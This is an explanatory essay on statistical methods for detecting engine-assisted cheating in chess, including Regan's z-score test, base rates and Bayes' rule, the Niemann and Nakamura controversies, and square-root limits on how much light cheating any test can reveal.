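A chess site has more data on a game than the moves. Price's *Chess cheating* summarizes the methods Chess.com described in 2022. The site compares moves with an engine's after removing some openings and endgames that players memorize. It compares players with their own past results and with their peers. It also checks whether they spend more time on hard moves than on easy ones, and whether they leave the browser window during a game.

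Leaving the window is most suspicious when better moves follow. Price gives the example of a player who loses 4 centipawns per move while staying on the page and only 1 after returning from another window. Even this could be innocent, since someone may check Facebook only when the next move is easy. A cheat can also avoid leaving the window by running the engine on a second device. Chess.com combines some of its evidence on move quality into a "Strength Score", but Price believed the formula was unpublished. If so, outsiders can't calculate how often the score flags honest players.

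Regan shows how much a second kind of evidence could add. If the moves give a score of $z_1$ and the telemetry gives $z_2$, and the two are independent and equally weighted, the combined score is

$$z = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two scores of 3.5 combine to 4.95, which lowers the odds of a chance result from about one in 4,300 to one in 2.7 million. This calculation assumes the two scores are independent, so both have to account for the difficulty of the positions. Otherwise, the combined score could count the same easy positions twice.

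Lichess, a free chess site, makes its detection code public. *Detecting Fair Play Violations in Chess Using Neural Networks*, by Iavich and Kevanishvili, describes its program Irwin, which analyzes games with Stockfish and passes the results to a neural network. Irwin's error rate can't be determined from the code alone because it depends on the players being judged, and the paper does not report it.

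Iavich and Kevanishvili built a neural classifier whose inputs include the player's rating, the centipawn loss according to several engines, and the time spent on each move. It also uses Maia, a family of models trained to predict human moves. They collected 25,000 games, including some by grandmasters and known cheats, and report about 98% accuracy at telling human play from engine play. Keren points out that investigators can use models like Maia to compare a player with people in general or with that player's own past.

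That figure comes from the easiest version of the problem. The researchers left out games in which a person played with an engine's help, and they acknowledge this as a notable limitation. Their result therefore applies to bots and to people who copy every move, but not to people who use an engine for only some of their moves.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use, for the same reason as in the cancer example. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of both human and engine games right. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 98% of its flags will be correct, but on a set where one game in 50 involves an engine, only half will be. A program that never flagged anything would also be 98% accurate on that second set. If the classifier's errors are independent, someone who plays 100 honest games has an 87% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

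### Two systems and one player

The Niemann affair is a rare case in which Regan and a platform both published findings about the same person. After Carlsen's hints in September 2022, Niemann admitted cheating in an online tournament when he was 12. Bay News 9's *Report chess grandmaster likely cheated in more than 100 online games* (2022) reports that he also admitted cheating in unrated games when he was 16. In October Chess.com released a 72-page report concluding that he had "likely cheated" in over 100 online games between July 2015 and August 2020. According to *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games*, these included games in several prize events and some that he was streaming.

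Two weeks earlier, Regan had announced that Niemann's games from the previous two years, both online and over the board (face to face), looked normal. His finding and Chess.com's hardly overlap in time, though many readers thought they contradicted each other. Chess.com's allegations end in August 2020, about when Regan's two years begin. Chess.com also had telemetry from its own site.

Both sides had only the moves to judge the in-person games by, and they largely agreed about those games. PC Gamer's *Chess scandal re-ignites* quotes the Chess.com report as finding "a lack of concrete statistical evidence" that Niemann had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game.

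*Chess.com release 72-page Hans Niemann report* (McGourty, 2022) quotes Chess.com on "apparent anomalies" in Niemann's rise. Price notes that Niemann improved faster between the ages of 11 and 19 than any other player on record, and was willing to bet that Niemann had also cheated in person. But some player would have the fastest rise even if everyone were honest. Measuring how unusual Niemann's rise was with a z-score requires a prediction of how honest players improve. Nobody can make that measurement yet, because, as Regan said in 2024, there is a lack of comprehensive studies of how young players' ratings grow, which the controversy exposed.

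A strong tournament result can mislead, because a player can achieve one without help by playing at his usual level while his opponents play below theirs. After Niemann won the 2022 Capablanca Memorial, amateur analysts ran his games through engines and published the results as proof that he had cheated. One grandmaster privately called a video about the tournament "pretty damning". Regan found that Niemann's accuracy there was almost exactly what his rating predicted, and that his opponents had played worse than their ratings predicted.

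Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million in October 2022. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com reinstated Niemann's account but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their in-person game. The settlement left the allegations about online games unresolved.

### The cost of caution

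Critics object that Regan's test misses cheats, and he partly agrees. In 2022 he wrote that he had accepted "lower sensitivity and predictivity" to keep the method explainable and make it more robust. He considers neural methods brittle, meaning that small changes in their input can produce badly wrong answers. In a 2024 talk he listed questions to ask about any such test, and answered "Yes" to whether his was safe and "Can improve?" to whether it was sensitive.

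When designing his model, Regan first planned to measure the distance between whole distributions of moves, but realized that the results would be difficult to explain. He chose the weighted-dice model instead, so that the rest of the calculation would use centuries-old mathematics. This matters in a disciplinary hearing because an accused player can hire another expert to check the predicted probability of each move, which is much harder to do with the output of a neural network.

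More complicated methods don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) tests an alternative that accounts for the order of moves, and reports that a simulated cheat who used an engine for only a handful of moves per game was very hard to catch.

Regan also argues that low sensitivity doesn't make a flag less trustworthy. Suppose that 2% of 30,000 online players cheat, and that the test flags z-scores of 4 or more, which about one honest player in 30,000 reaches by luck. If the test catches all 600 cheats, the odds that a flagged player is guilty are about 600 to 1. If it catches only 60, Regan argues that the odds stay at 600 to 1 rather than falling to 60 to 1, because a less sensitive test would also be less likely to flag the one lucky honest player.

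This is hard to reconcile with his calibration, which gives an honest player about a one in 30,000 chance of scoring 4 or higher, no matter how many cheats the test catches. A test that misses nine cheats in ten therefore produces less reliable flags than one that catches more, unless honest players get high scores less often than the bell curve predicts.

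## False positives and what a flag is worth

About one honest record in 31,574 reaches a z-score of 4 by chance. The odds that a player with such a score cheated also depend on the base rate of cheating, as in the cancer example, so they are not necessarily 31,573 to 1.

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. If $b$ is the base rate, $w$ is the test's power and $\alpha$ is its false-positive rate, the odds that a flagged player cheated are

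$$\frac{P(\text{cheat})}{P(\text{honest})} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{w}{\alpha}$$

Suppose that one in 10,000 players cheats over the board and that the test catches all of them. Among 100,000 players, it will flag 10 cheats and about three honest players, so the odds that a flagged player cheated are only about 3 to 1. If one in 50 players cheats, as Regan supposes for online chess, the odds are over 600 to 1.

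Both figures assume the test catches every cheat. If it catches only one in ten, the online odds fall to about 64 to 1. Over the board, it would flag one cheat and three honest players, so a flagged player would probably be innocent.

These odds apply to everyone who scores 4 or more, as a group. That group includes people with scores of 6 or 7, who are almost certainly cheats, so the case against someone who scores exactly 4 is weaker. If cheats' scores follow a bell curve as wide as that of honest players, a cheat is at most $e^{z^2/2}$ times as likely as an honest player to score exactly $z$, wherever the cheats' curve is centered. For a score of 4, the limit is 2,981. Over the board, with one cheat in 10,000 players, someone who scores 4 is therefore at least three times as likely to be innocent as guilty. Online, with one in 50, the odds of guilt are at most 61 to 1.

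### Where the base rates come from

The base rates are Regan's estimates. In his 2022 slides, he put a question mark after the in-person range of one in 5,000 to one in 10,000. He put the online rate between one in 100 and one in 50, a narrower range than the estimate given earlier. In 2025, he called one in 10,000 "the most commonly spoken estimate" and wrote that it was consistent with his experience and "broad data", though perhaps a little low. Neither document includes a count of cases to support the number.

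Cheats are hard to count because investigators can only count the ones they catch. If they catch a tenth, the true rate is ten times the rate they observe, but nobody knows what fraction they catch. Online, account closures provide a rough check. Chess.com closed the accounts of 0.52% of its active users in January 2026, about one in 190, which is roughly half the lowest online rate in Regan's slides. But closures are only loosely related to the number of cheats, as noted earlier.

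The base rate also depends on which group the investigator puts the player in. Regan notes that if officials have already caught several cheats at an event, the next high score there is more likely to come from another cheat. This reasoning is sound, but it means two players with identical records can face different odds of guilt because of what other people did.

### Looking at many players

An official who examines enough honest players will find some with remarkable scores. Regan's *Littlewood's Law* (2013) compares this to spilling a bag of 100 marbles on a white carpet. A marble drawn blindly from the bag probably won't be unusually shiny, but someone looking at the carpet will notice the shiniest one first.

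Suppose a low-rated player does surprisingly well in a 100-player tournament, an arbiter asks for a test, and the z-score is 2.5. Regan's advice in this case is to do "absolutely nothing". Only one honest player in 161 would score that high, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of 100 honest players would. Since players with high z-scores tend to get good results, the player who attracted attention is probably the one with the high z-score.

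The same thing happens over one player's career. A professional who plays 150 tournaments honestly has a 78% chance of at least one performance so good that it would be expected only once in 100 tournaments. Regan jokes that a professional with no such performance most likely earns a living mainly from teaching or writing, and so hasn't played much.

In 2013 Regan counted about 1,000 performances a week in a widely read digest of tournament games. At that rate, some honest player would reach a z-score of 4 by chance about every seven months, and 5 about every 60 years. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 records a year, about twice as many as the digest. If every player in those events were honest, about 135 records a year would still reach 3, and about three would reach 4.

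A run of positions with obvious moves seems a more likely explanation than cheating for the screening score of 75 that Regan found in 2023. That score corresponds to a z-score of 5, which honest play should produce only about once every 35 years if scores follow a bell curve, so luck alone is an unconvincing explanation. But screening ignores how forcing the positions were, so extreme scores should be more common than the bell curve predicts. The player also scored only 4 out of 9 in the event, and someone copying an engine throughout would be expected to score far more.

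Regan treats the base rate and the look-elsewhere effect as separate reasons for caution. The base rate affects the odds that a flagged player is guilty, while the look-elsewhere effect concerns how many innocent players are accused. Testing twice as many players doubles both the false flags and the true ones, so the odds of guilt for each flagged player stay the same. Chess.com's January figures imply about 29 million active users. If the site ran a test like Regan's on each of them once a month and closed every account that scored 4 or more, it would close about 930 honest accounts a month, or 11,000 a year, even though nearly all its closures could be correct.

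Testing the same player many times raises that player's chance of being falsely flagged. An accuser who tests 20 separate stretches of games and reports only the most suspicious has a false-positive rate nearly 20 times the rate calculated for one stretch. Trying several engines or measures of accuracy also raises the rate, but by less because the results overlap. Checking again after every game raises it too, unless the test is designed to stay valid under continuous monitoring.

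### How sure a panel has to be

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears appeals from many sports, uses a standard of proof called "comfortable satisfaction". It is stricter than the balance of probability used in civil cases, but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Regan interprets it as 99% to 99.9% confidence in guilt and favors 99.5%, or one wrong decision in 200. That is demanding for a standard meant to be weaker than criminal proof. He also notes that under CAS practice the required confidence should rise with the seriousness of the consequences.

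Bayes' rule gives the z-score needed for 99.5% confidence. The table lists it for the four base rates at the ends of the ranges in Regan's 2022 slides, first for a test that catches every cheat and then for one that catches 10% of them.

| Share of players who cheat | Test catches all | Test catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.89 | 5.33 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 4.75 | 5.20 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
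| 1 in 50 | 3.71 | 4.26 |

Regan's threshold for a verdict on statistics alone is a z-score of 5, the level at which particle physicists announce a discovery. In his 2013 talk *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, he allowed that 4.75 or even 4.5 might be enough. If one over-the-board player in 10,000 cheats, a threshold of 5 gives 99.5% confidence only if the test catches at least 57% of cheats. That seems achievable for players who use an engine on every move but doubtful for those who use one selectively, so Regan's choice of 5 is not excessively cautious.

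Regan wrote in 2013 that every case before that year had scored around 3 or somewhat higher, and that he was "actually shocked" when one player scored well over 5 in a single tournament. A score around 3 can't support a verdict by itself. In over-the-board chess, even if the test catches every cheat, the odds are more than 13 to 1 that a player flagged at a threshold of 3 is innocent.

Scores between 2.5 and 5 have to be weighed with other evidence. According to Regan, a score must be at least 2.5 to carry much weight in such a case, and there is no sharp line between 2.5 and 5. FIDE's regulations do not specify that officials use his formulas or software.

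A flag at a threshold of 2.5 multiplies the odds of guilt by at most 161. To get from one in 10,000 to 99.5% confidence, the other evidence must be at least about 12,000 times as common among cheats as among honest players. Catching someone reading engine moves in a bathroom could meet that standard, but a phone ringing in a bag under the chair probably wouldn't.

### Adding other evidence

Regan discusses a player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, which about one honest player in 2,000 would reach. He guesses that at most 10 players a year dress like that, so an honest player would combine the sweater with such a score only once in 200 years. If officials kept a list of ten equally rare warning signs, they would wrongly flag an honest player about once in 20 years.

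That calculation leaves out how rarely a cheat would turn up in a sweater. If sweaters were no more common among cheats than among other players, and one player in 10,000 cheated, a cheat in a sweater would appear only once in 1,000 years. Honest players would then produce the combination five times as often as cheats. The sweater, however rare, is evidence only because it can hide a device, which makes cheats more likely to wear one. If cheats were 100 times as likely as other players to wear one, the odds of guilt would be about 20 to 1.

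Regan calls it selection bias to judge a player by green sneakers, which are rare but have no connection to cheating. He also argues that a neutral behavior can strengthen a case if it is rare and officials aren't keeping a long list of such behaviors, but Bayes' rule doesn't support this argument. In the sweater case, his improved model later gave scores above 5, and above 6 once more games were found, so the verdict did not need to depend on clothing.

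Evidence that comes as a second z-score is easier to combine. Regan's formula, described earlier, turns two independent scores of 3.5 into 4.95, and the chance of a score at least that high is one in 2.7 million. Multiplying the two separate chances gives one in 18 million, which is too low because it covers only cases where both scores reach 3.5. It leaves out other pairs with the same total, such as a 2 and a 5, which would be just as incriminating.

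With a base rate of one in 10,000 and perfect power, a combined score of 4.95 gives odds of about 270 to 1. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because both are high when the positions are easy, the combined score is only 4.34 and the odds fall to 14 to 1. A second score can also help the accused. If the moves give 3.5 and the telemetry gives 0, the combined score is 2.47. Regan's formula also allows unequal weights, but investigators need to choose them before they see the results, or they could give the most weight to whichever score looks worst for the accused.

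### Nakamura's 46 games

In November 2023 Kramnik suggested on his Chess.com blog that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, might have cheated on the site. His evidence was a run of 46 games, each with three minutes per player, in which Nakamura won 45 and drew one. Kramnik published a table giving Nakamura a performance rating of 3627 for the run, compared with his actual rating of about 3300, and argued that such a run was very improbable.

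*Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) calls this the prosecutor's fallacy, treating the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence. Its best-known example is Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two children. The prosecution put the chance of two natural deaths at one in 73 million, a figure that also wrongly assumed the deaths were independent.

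The run was less improbable than it looks. Nakamura's opponents had an average rating of 2933, and the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 0.89 per game against them. Maharaj and colleagues treat that as his chance of winning each game. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

$$46 \times 0.8916^{45} \times 0.1084 \approx 0.0286$$

For a base rate they used a remark by Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, who told the press that the rate online "must be 1 in 10,000". They also assumed that a cheat would be certain to produce such a run. The odds of innocence are then 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, which is a probability of more than 99.6%. (The paper's closing discussion gives it as 99.9%, apparently by mistake.)

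Most of that confidence comes from Anand's remark. By itself, the run makes cheating 35 times as likely as it was before. Maharaj and colleagues also tried a base rate of about one in 500, which lowers the probability of innocence to 93.5%. With Regan's online rates it falls much further:

| Base rate | Probability of innocence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Anand) | 99.7% |
| 1 in 500 | 93.5% |
| 1 in 100 (Regan, low) | 74% |
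| 1 in 50 (Regan, high) | 58% |

It isn't clear that any of these rates applies to Nakamura. Regan's rates are for online players in general, but Maharaj and colleagues argue that cheating is rarer at the top because elite players have reputations to lose. Anand's estimate was offhand, and it is 100 to 200 times lower than Regan's online rates, so they can't both be right about online players in general.

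The other assumptions matter too. Few cheats would be certain to score 45.5 out of 46, especially if they wanted to avoid suspicion. If only one in ten cheats scored that high, the odds of innocence would be ten times as high, and the lowest figure in the table would rise from 58% to 93%. But a draw counts as half a point, so if some games are drawn, an expected score of 0.89 means a less than 89% chance of winning. If one game in 20 were drawn, Nakamura would have about an 87% chance of winning each game and only about a 0.5% chance of scoring at least 45.5. With Anand's base rate, that lowers the probability of innocence to 98%.

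Nakamura instead pointed out that he had played more than 3,500 games on the site and that Kramnik had picked out 46 of them. Maharaj and colleagues reject this argument too, because it breaks the likelihood principle, under which the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are given each hypothesis. A researcher's reasons for stopping data collection therefore shouldn't affect the conclusion.

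The likelihood principle doesn't refute Nakamura's objection, because it applies to all of the data and Kramnik did more than decide when to stop. He chose an extreme stretch of games and left out the rest. A Bayesian would have to include the other games, or else use the prior probability that Nakamura would cheat in this particular stretch, which is lower than the probability that he would cheat at some point in 3,500 games. Both corrections weaken the case against Nakamura.

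A run like this is ordinary for someone who plays so many games against much weaker opponents. As a rough calculation, if Nakamura played 3,500 games against opponents as strong as those in this run, they would contain 76 separate blocks of 46. With a 2.9% chance per block, the chance of at least one such result without cheating would be 89%. Using the 0.5% figure, which allows for draws, it would be about a third, and counting overlapping stretches would raise it.

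Some of Nakamura's defenders also overstated their case. The grandmaster Ben Finegold tweeted that the chance Nakamura had cheated was 0%. Maharaj and colleagues point out that no evidence can change the mind of someone who starts from a probability of exactly zero.

### The ruling against Kramnik

Kramnik also accused other players, including David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster. Naroditsky spoke openly about the strain and died in October 2025, aged 29. FIDE filed a complaint the following month, as reported in ChessBase's *FIDE opens case against former World Champion Vladimir Kramnik* (2025). On July 3, 2026, FIDE announced the two-year ban described earlier, in a statement that names Navara and Naroditsky "as well as other players" but not Nakamura.

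According to the statement, the ethics chamber found Kramnik responsible for bullying, psychological abuse, unjustified public accusations and failing to cooperate with a fair-play investigation. It dismissed charges about his honesty and integrity and a charge that he had harmed FIDE's reputation. The second year of the ban applies only if he commits another breach during a three-year probation. The chamber also ordered 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community.

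The chamber punished Kramnik for how he made the accusations. It did not decide whether his method could detect cheating, because he had not fully disclosed it. FIDE's rules require such suspicions to go through a confidential procedure with appropriate evidence. Confidentiality matters because of the arithmetic above. An official who privately investigates ten players with z-scores around 3 may find one cheat and do little harm to the other nine, but someone who posts all ten names online has publicly accused nine innocent people.

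Kramnik rejected the decision and, according to World Chess, said FIDE was penalizing him for "raising legitimate concerns". A week after the ruling, he appealed within FIDE, alleging repeated procedural violations (Aleshin, 2026, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*). He then appealed to CAS, which set a hearing for December 4, 2026 (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*). In September he also said he had sued FIDE in a Lausanne district court for about $675,000 in damages.

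## How many decisions a verdict needs

Whether a cheat reaches a z-score of 5 depends mainly on how many moves the investigator has and how much the help raises the match rate. Suppose an honest player matches the engine's first choice with probability $p$ on every move, and help raises this by $\Delta$. After $n$ moves, the cheat should have $n\Delta$ more matches than the test predicts. The standard deviation of the number of matches is about $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, so the cheat's expected z-score is

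$$\frac{n\Delta}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}} = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

If this only equals the threshold, bad luck will leave the cheat below it half the time. To catch 90% of cheats, the expected score has to be 1.28 above the threshold, because 90% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its center. Calling this margin $z_{\text{power}}$ and solving for $n$ gives

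$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\text{threshold}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\; p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

This example assumes that an honest player matches the reference engine on 50% of moves and that constant help raises the rate to 75%. (Someone who copied the reference engine would match it nearly every time, but a cheat may use a different program or ignore some of its suggestions.) With a threshold of 5 and 90% power, the formula gives $6.28^2 \times 0.25 / 0.25^2$, or about 158 moves. If the player takes help on only one move in ten, the match rate rises by just 2.5 points, and the test needs 100 times as many moves. The table assumes 25 usable moves per game because, by Regan's count, 100 moves usually take four games.

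| Moves with help | Rise in match rate | Moves needed | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 points | 158 | 6 |
| 1 in 2 | 12.5 points | 631 | 25 |
| 1 in 4 | 6.25 points | 2,500 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 points | 15,800 | 630 |
| 1 in 25 | 1 point | 98,600 | 3,900 |

A professional who makes 1,500 significant decisions a year would need more than ten years to make 15,800. A nine-round tournament gives a player about 225 moves, which is enough only if the player takes help on at least 84% of them. Someone who took help on half the moves would have an expected score of 3.75, or 3.2 to 3.4 after Regan's reduction for dependence between moves. Regan's cases before 2013 had scores of about that size. The same reduction raises every sample size in the table by 23% to 38%.

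Even with the threshold lowered to 2.5, the lowest score that carries much weight alongside other evidence, the test needs about 5,700 moves to catch someone who takes help on one move in ten.

### The most a record can reveal

A better test might need fewer moves, but there is a limit to what it can save. The limit comes from the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the record under cheating, $P_1$, with its probability under honest play, $P_0$. If the moves are independent, it is a product over moves:

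$$\Lambda = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P_1(x_t)}{P_0(x_t)}$$

Under Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt after seeing the record are the prior odds times $\Lambda$. In the example with constant help, each match multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, and each miss multiplies them by 0.25/0.50 = 0.5.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma says that if the investigator knows both probabilities exactly, the best test is to flag the player when $\Lambda$ is large enough. In symbols, choose a cutoff $\tau$ so that honest players reach it with probability $\alpha$. Then for any other set of records $A$ that an investigator might decide to flag,

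$$P_0(A) \le \alpha = P_0(\Lambda \ge \tau) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P_1(A) \le P_1(\Lambda \ge \tau)$$

No other test with the same false-positive rate catches more cheats.

If the investigator has only a list of matches and misses, and $p$ is the same for every move, $\Lambda$ depends only on the number of matches, so counting them is the best possible test. In real games, however, $p$ varies with the position. Suppose a cheat copies the engine on one move in ten, chosen at random. A match multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.01 in a position where 90% of honest players would match the engine, but by 1.4 where 20% would. A miss multiplies them by 0.9 in both positions. The difference between a match and a miss therefore carries nearly four times as much evidence in the harder position, but the z-score for matches weights both positions equally.

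Knowing in which positions a cheat takes help can greatly reduce the number of moves a test needs. Suppose a fifth of positions are hard, and honest players match the engine 30% of the time in those and 55% elsewhere. A cheat takes help in half of the hard positions, which is one move in ten overall, and matches 75% of the time when helped. A test on all moves needs about 4,700 moves, while a test on the hard positions alone needs only 164, which the player would meet in about 820 moves. The investigator has to choose the hard positions before seeing the results, because trying many subsets and reporting the most suspicious one would bring back the look-elsewhere effect.

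In an extreme example from *Chess Signatures of Play*, Christian Turk and Nicholas Polson simulated honest games and then rearranged the quality of the moves so that the best ones fell in the hardest positions. This left the match rate, centipawn loss and z-score unchanged, so the z-score could do no better than chance. Their test, which uses the order of events, caught 61% of these simulated cheats within 40 games. A real cheat would have to play unusually badly in easy positions to keep those measures unchanged, so the example shows a weakness in the z-score more than a likely way to cheat.

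### Evidence per move

The average evidence from one move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected logarithm of the factor by which the move changes the odds:

$$D(P_1\|P_0) = \sum_x P_1(x)\,\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

For constant help, the divergence $D$ is $0.75\ln 1.5 + 0.25\ln 0.5$, or 0.131, so a typical move multiplies the odds by $e^{0.131}$, or 1.14. For help on one move in ten, $D$ is 0.00125. When the moves are independent, their divergences add, so the total over $n$ moves is $nD$.

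Raising the probability of guilt from one in 10,000 to 99.5% means multiplying the odds by about two million, which has a natural logarithm of 14.5. If evidence accumulates at the average rate, this takes 111 moves when the player has help on every move and 11,600 when the player has help on one move in ten.

Stein's lemma connects the divergence to error rates. If the investigator holds the power fixed at, say, 90%, the lowest achievable false-positive rate $\alpha_n$ shrinks exponentially as the record grows:

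$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\ln \alpha_n = -D(P_1\|P_0)$$

An honest player has about a one in 3.5 million chance of scoring 5 or more, and the natural logarithm of 3.5 million is 15.1. Dividing by 0.131 gives 115 moves, fewer than the 158 calculated earlier, because the lemma covers only the long-run rate and leaves out the extra moves needed for 90% power.

Turk and Polson use similar arithmetic for a test that an investigator can check after every game. They convert each game into a number that averages at most 1 for an honest player, and keep a running product of these numbers. The chance that an honest player's product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, no matter how often the investigator looks. If cheating raises the logarithm of the product by $c$ per game on average, the product takes roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)/c$ games on average to reach $1/\alpha$.

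In a simulation of heavy assistance, $c$ was 0.313. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula predicts detection after 14.7 games, and the median among the cheats the test caught was 14. For moderate assistance $c$ was only 0.029, so the formula predicts 158 games.

Turk and Polson also simulated cheats who took help on a fixed number of moves in each 40-move game. Over 40 games, at a 1% false-positive rate, their test caught almost nobody who took help on five moves or fewer per game, 15% of those who took help on eight, and 79% of those who took help on twelve. A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for a verdict based on statistics alone.

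### The square-root law

Suppose a player takes help on $k$ moves out of $n$, and each time it raises the chance of a match by $\Delta$. Writing $\sigma$ for $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the expected z-score rises by

$$\frac{k\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

If the number of assisted moves, $k$, grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, the expected rise in the z-score stays constant however long the record gets. In the running example the rise is $k/(2\sqrt{n})$, so a cheat can keep it to 1 by taking help on $2\sqrt{n}$ moves. That is 20 moves over 4 games (five per game), 100 moves over 100 games (one per game), or 200 moves over 400 games (one every two games). With a rise of 1, a cheat has about a one in 32,000 chance of reaching a z-score of 5.

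The same law appears in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files such as photographs. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) sets out the simplest version, which is almost exactly the chess problem with bits in place of moves and ones in place of matches. A file has $n$ independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability $p$. A hidden message affects about $m$ of them at random, and those equal 1 with probability $q$. If $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, counting the ones eventually exposes the message with arbitrarily small error. If $m$ grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing.

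The second half of the proof uses KL divergence. When two sources are nearly identical, the divergence is proportional to the square of the difference between them. Help on $k$ of $n$ moves raises the average match rate by $k\Delta/n$, so the evidence in the whole record is approximately

$$n \times \frac{(k\Delta/n)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{k\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\right)^2$$

The total evidence is half the square of the rise in the z-score, so a rise of 1 gives total evidence of 0.5. Pinsker's inequality then implies that no test of the match record can have power more than 50 percentage points above its false-positive rate.

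Independence is a strong assumption, but *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) relaxes it, proving the law for files in which each element depends on the one before, as long as the hidden changes are independent of each other. Experiments also support the law. Ker and three colleagues tested three genuine hiding methods for *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, and Ker reports that the performance of real detectors followed the law.

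*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved a similar law for radio. A sender who uses a noisy channel $n$ times can hide a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. If the number of bits grows faster, either an observer will eventually detect the transmission or the recipient won't read it reliably. The proof assumes independent bell-curve noise of constant strength. The sender and recipient must share a secret that the observer lacks, and the sender must know a minimum level for the observer's noise.

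In chess, the counterpart of the shared secret is knowing which moves the player had help with. If telemetry identifies those moves, the investigator can test them alone, and the expected z-score becomes $\sqrt{k}\,\Delta/\sigma$, which does not depend on $n$. In the example, 158 marked moves would be enough whether they came from 6 games or 600. Window changes mark assisted moves imperfectly, so the real saving would be smaller.

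Better prediction doesn't remove the square root. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) let the observer learn as much as possible about the public signals on a channel and subtract them first. The amount a sender can hide is still proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, but the multiplier depends on the noise left after the subtraction. Accounting for forced moves in a human-choice model is similar to subtracting the public signals.

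The law also assumes that each change leaves a trace of similar size. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which the safe amount of hidden data grew roughly as $n^{0.85}$ over sets of up to 16,000 images. The researchers attributed this to images in which hidden data barely affected the detector's output. A chess cheat could similarly take help mostly where an honest player would probably find the engine's move anyway, but that help would seldom be worth much. Ker notes that if the altered source has exactly the same distribution as the innocent one, there is nothing to detect and the hidden share can stay constant.

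### When the prediction is slightly wrong

A cheat who takes help on a constant share of moves should eventually be caught, since the expected z-score keeps growing with $\sqrt{n}$. But so does the effect of any error in the model. If the predicted match rate is too low by $b$, an innocent player's expected z-score is

$$\frac{b\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model predicts 48% for a player whose honest rate is 50%. The player's expected z-score is then 0.5 after 158 moves, 4 after 10,000 and 5 after about 15,600. Catching help on one move in ten takes 15,800 moves, and a test that long would flag this innocent player about half the time.

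Regan estimates his model's relative error at about 4% for most rating levels, which would be 2 percentage points at a match rate of 50%. His course notes, *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 4* (University at Buffalo, 2025), put the error between 4% and 5% for ratings up to 2600 and above 7% at 2800. Errors on different moves can cancel out, so the average prediction isn't necessarily off by 2 points. In *Data Science Lessons From a Predictive Chess Model*, Regan (2023) says he trains the model so that its average match rate and scaled centipawn loss are unbiased.

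His checks suggest that the average error is much smaller. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) reports a check on 49,793 positions in which elite players had at least ten reasonable moves. The model predicted that they would find the engine's best move 31.07% of the time, and they found it 30.85% of the time. Chance could easily produce that gap. If the model underestimated an innocent player's 50% match rate by 0.2 percentage points, the player's expected z-score would reach 4 only after a million moves.

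However, a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular person. For example, a rating 125 points too low is enough to produce a 2-point error. Playing style could also matter. Regan found that people play captures, advancing moves and knight moves far more often than his model predicts. If unusually many of the engine's top moves in someone's games are of these types, that person may match the engine more often than the model predicts.

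Regan's trials with "Frankenstein players" would probably not reveal such individual differences, because the samples are short and mix games by different people, whose quirks tend to average out. Suppose honest players' true match rates vary around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. This would widen the spread of z-scores by only 4% over 225 moves, but over 10,000 moves it would more than double the spread, and about one honest player in 80 would reach a z-score of 5.

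An investigator can protect innocent players by subtracting the largest plausible error, $b$, from the observed excess. The sample size needed to catch a cheat then becomes

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\text{threshold}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\; p(1-p)}{(\Delta - b)^2}$$

With a 2-point allowance, catching someone who takes constant help requires about 187 moves instead of 158. For help on one move in ten, the requirement rises from 15,800 moves to about 395,000. If the player takes help on 8% of moves, or two per 25-move game, $\Delta$ is also 2 points and no amount of data is enough. These figures assume the model predicts the cheat's honest match rate exactly. If its estimate is too high, even more assistance can go undetected.

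Regan is comfortable with as few as 50 moves but warns that his model's simplicity causes problems when the number is far above 500. At 500 moves, a 2-point error adds only 0.9 to the expected z-score. The test is therefore best suited to detecting heavy cheating over a few events. Adding years of games to look for light cheating is risky.

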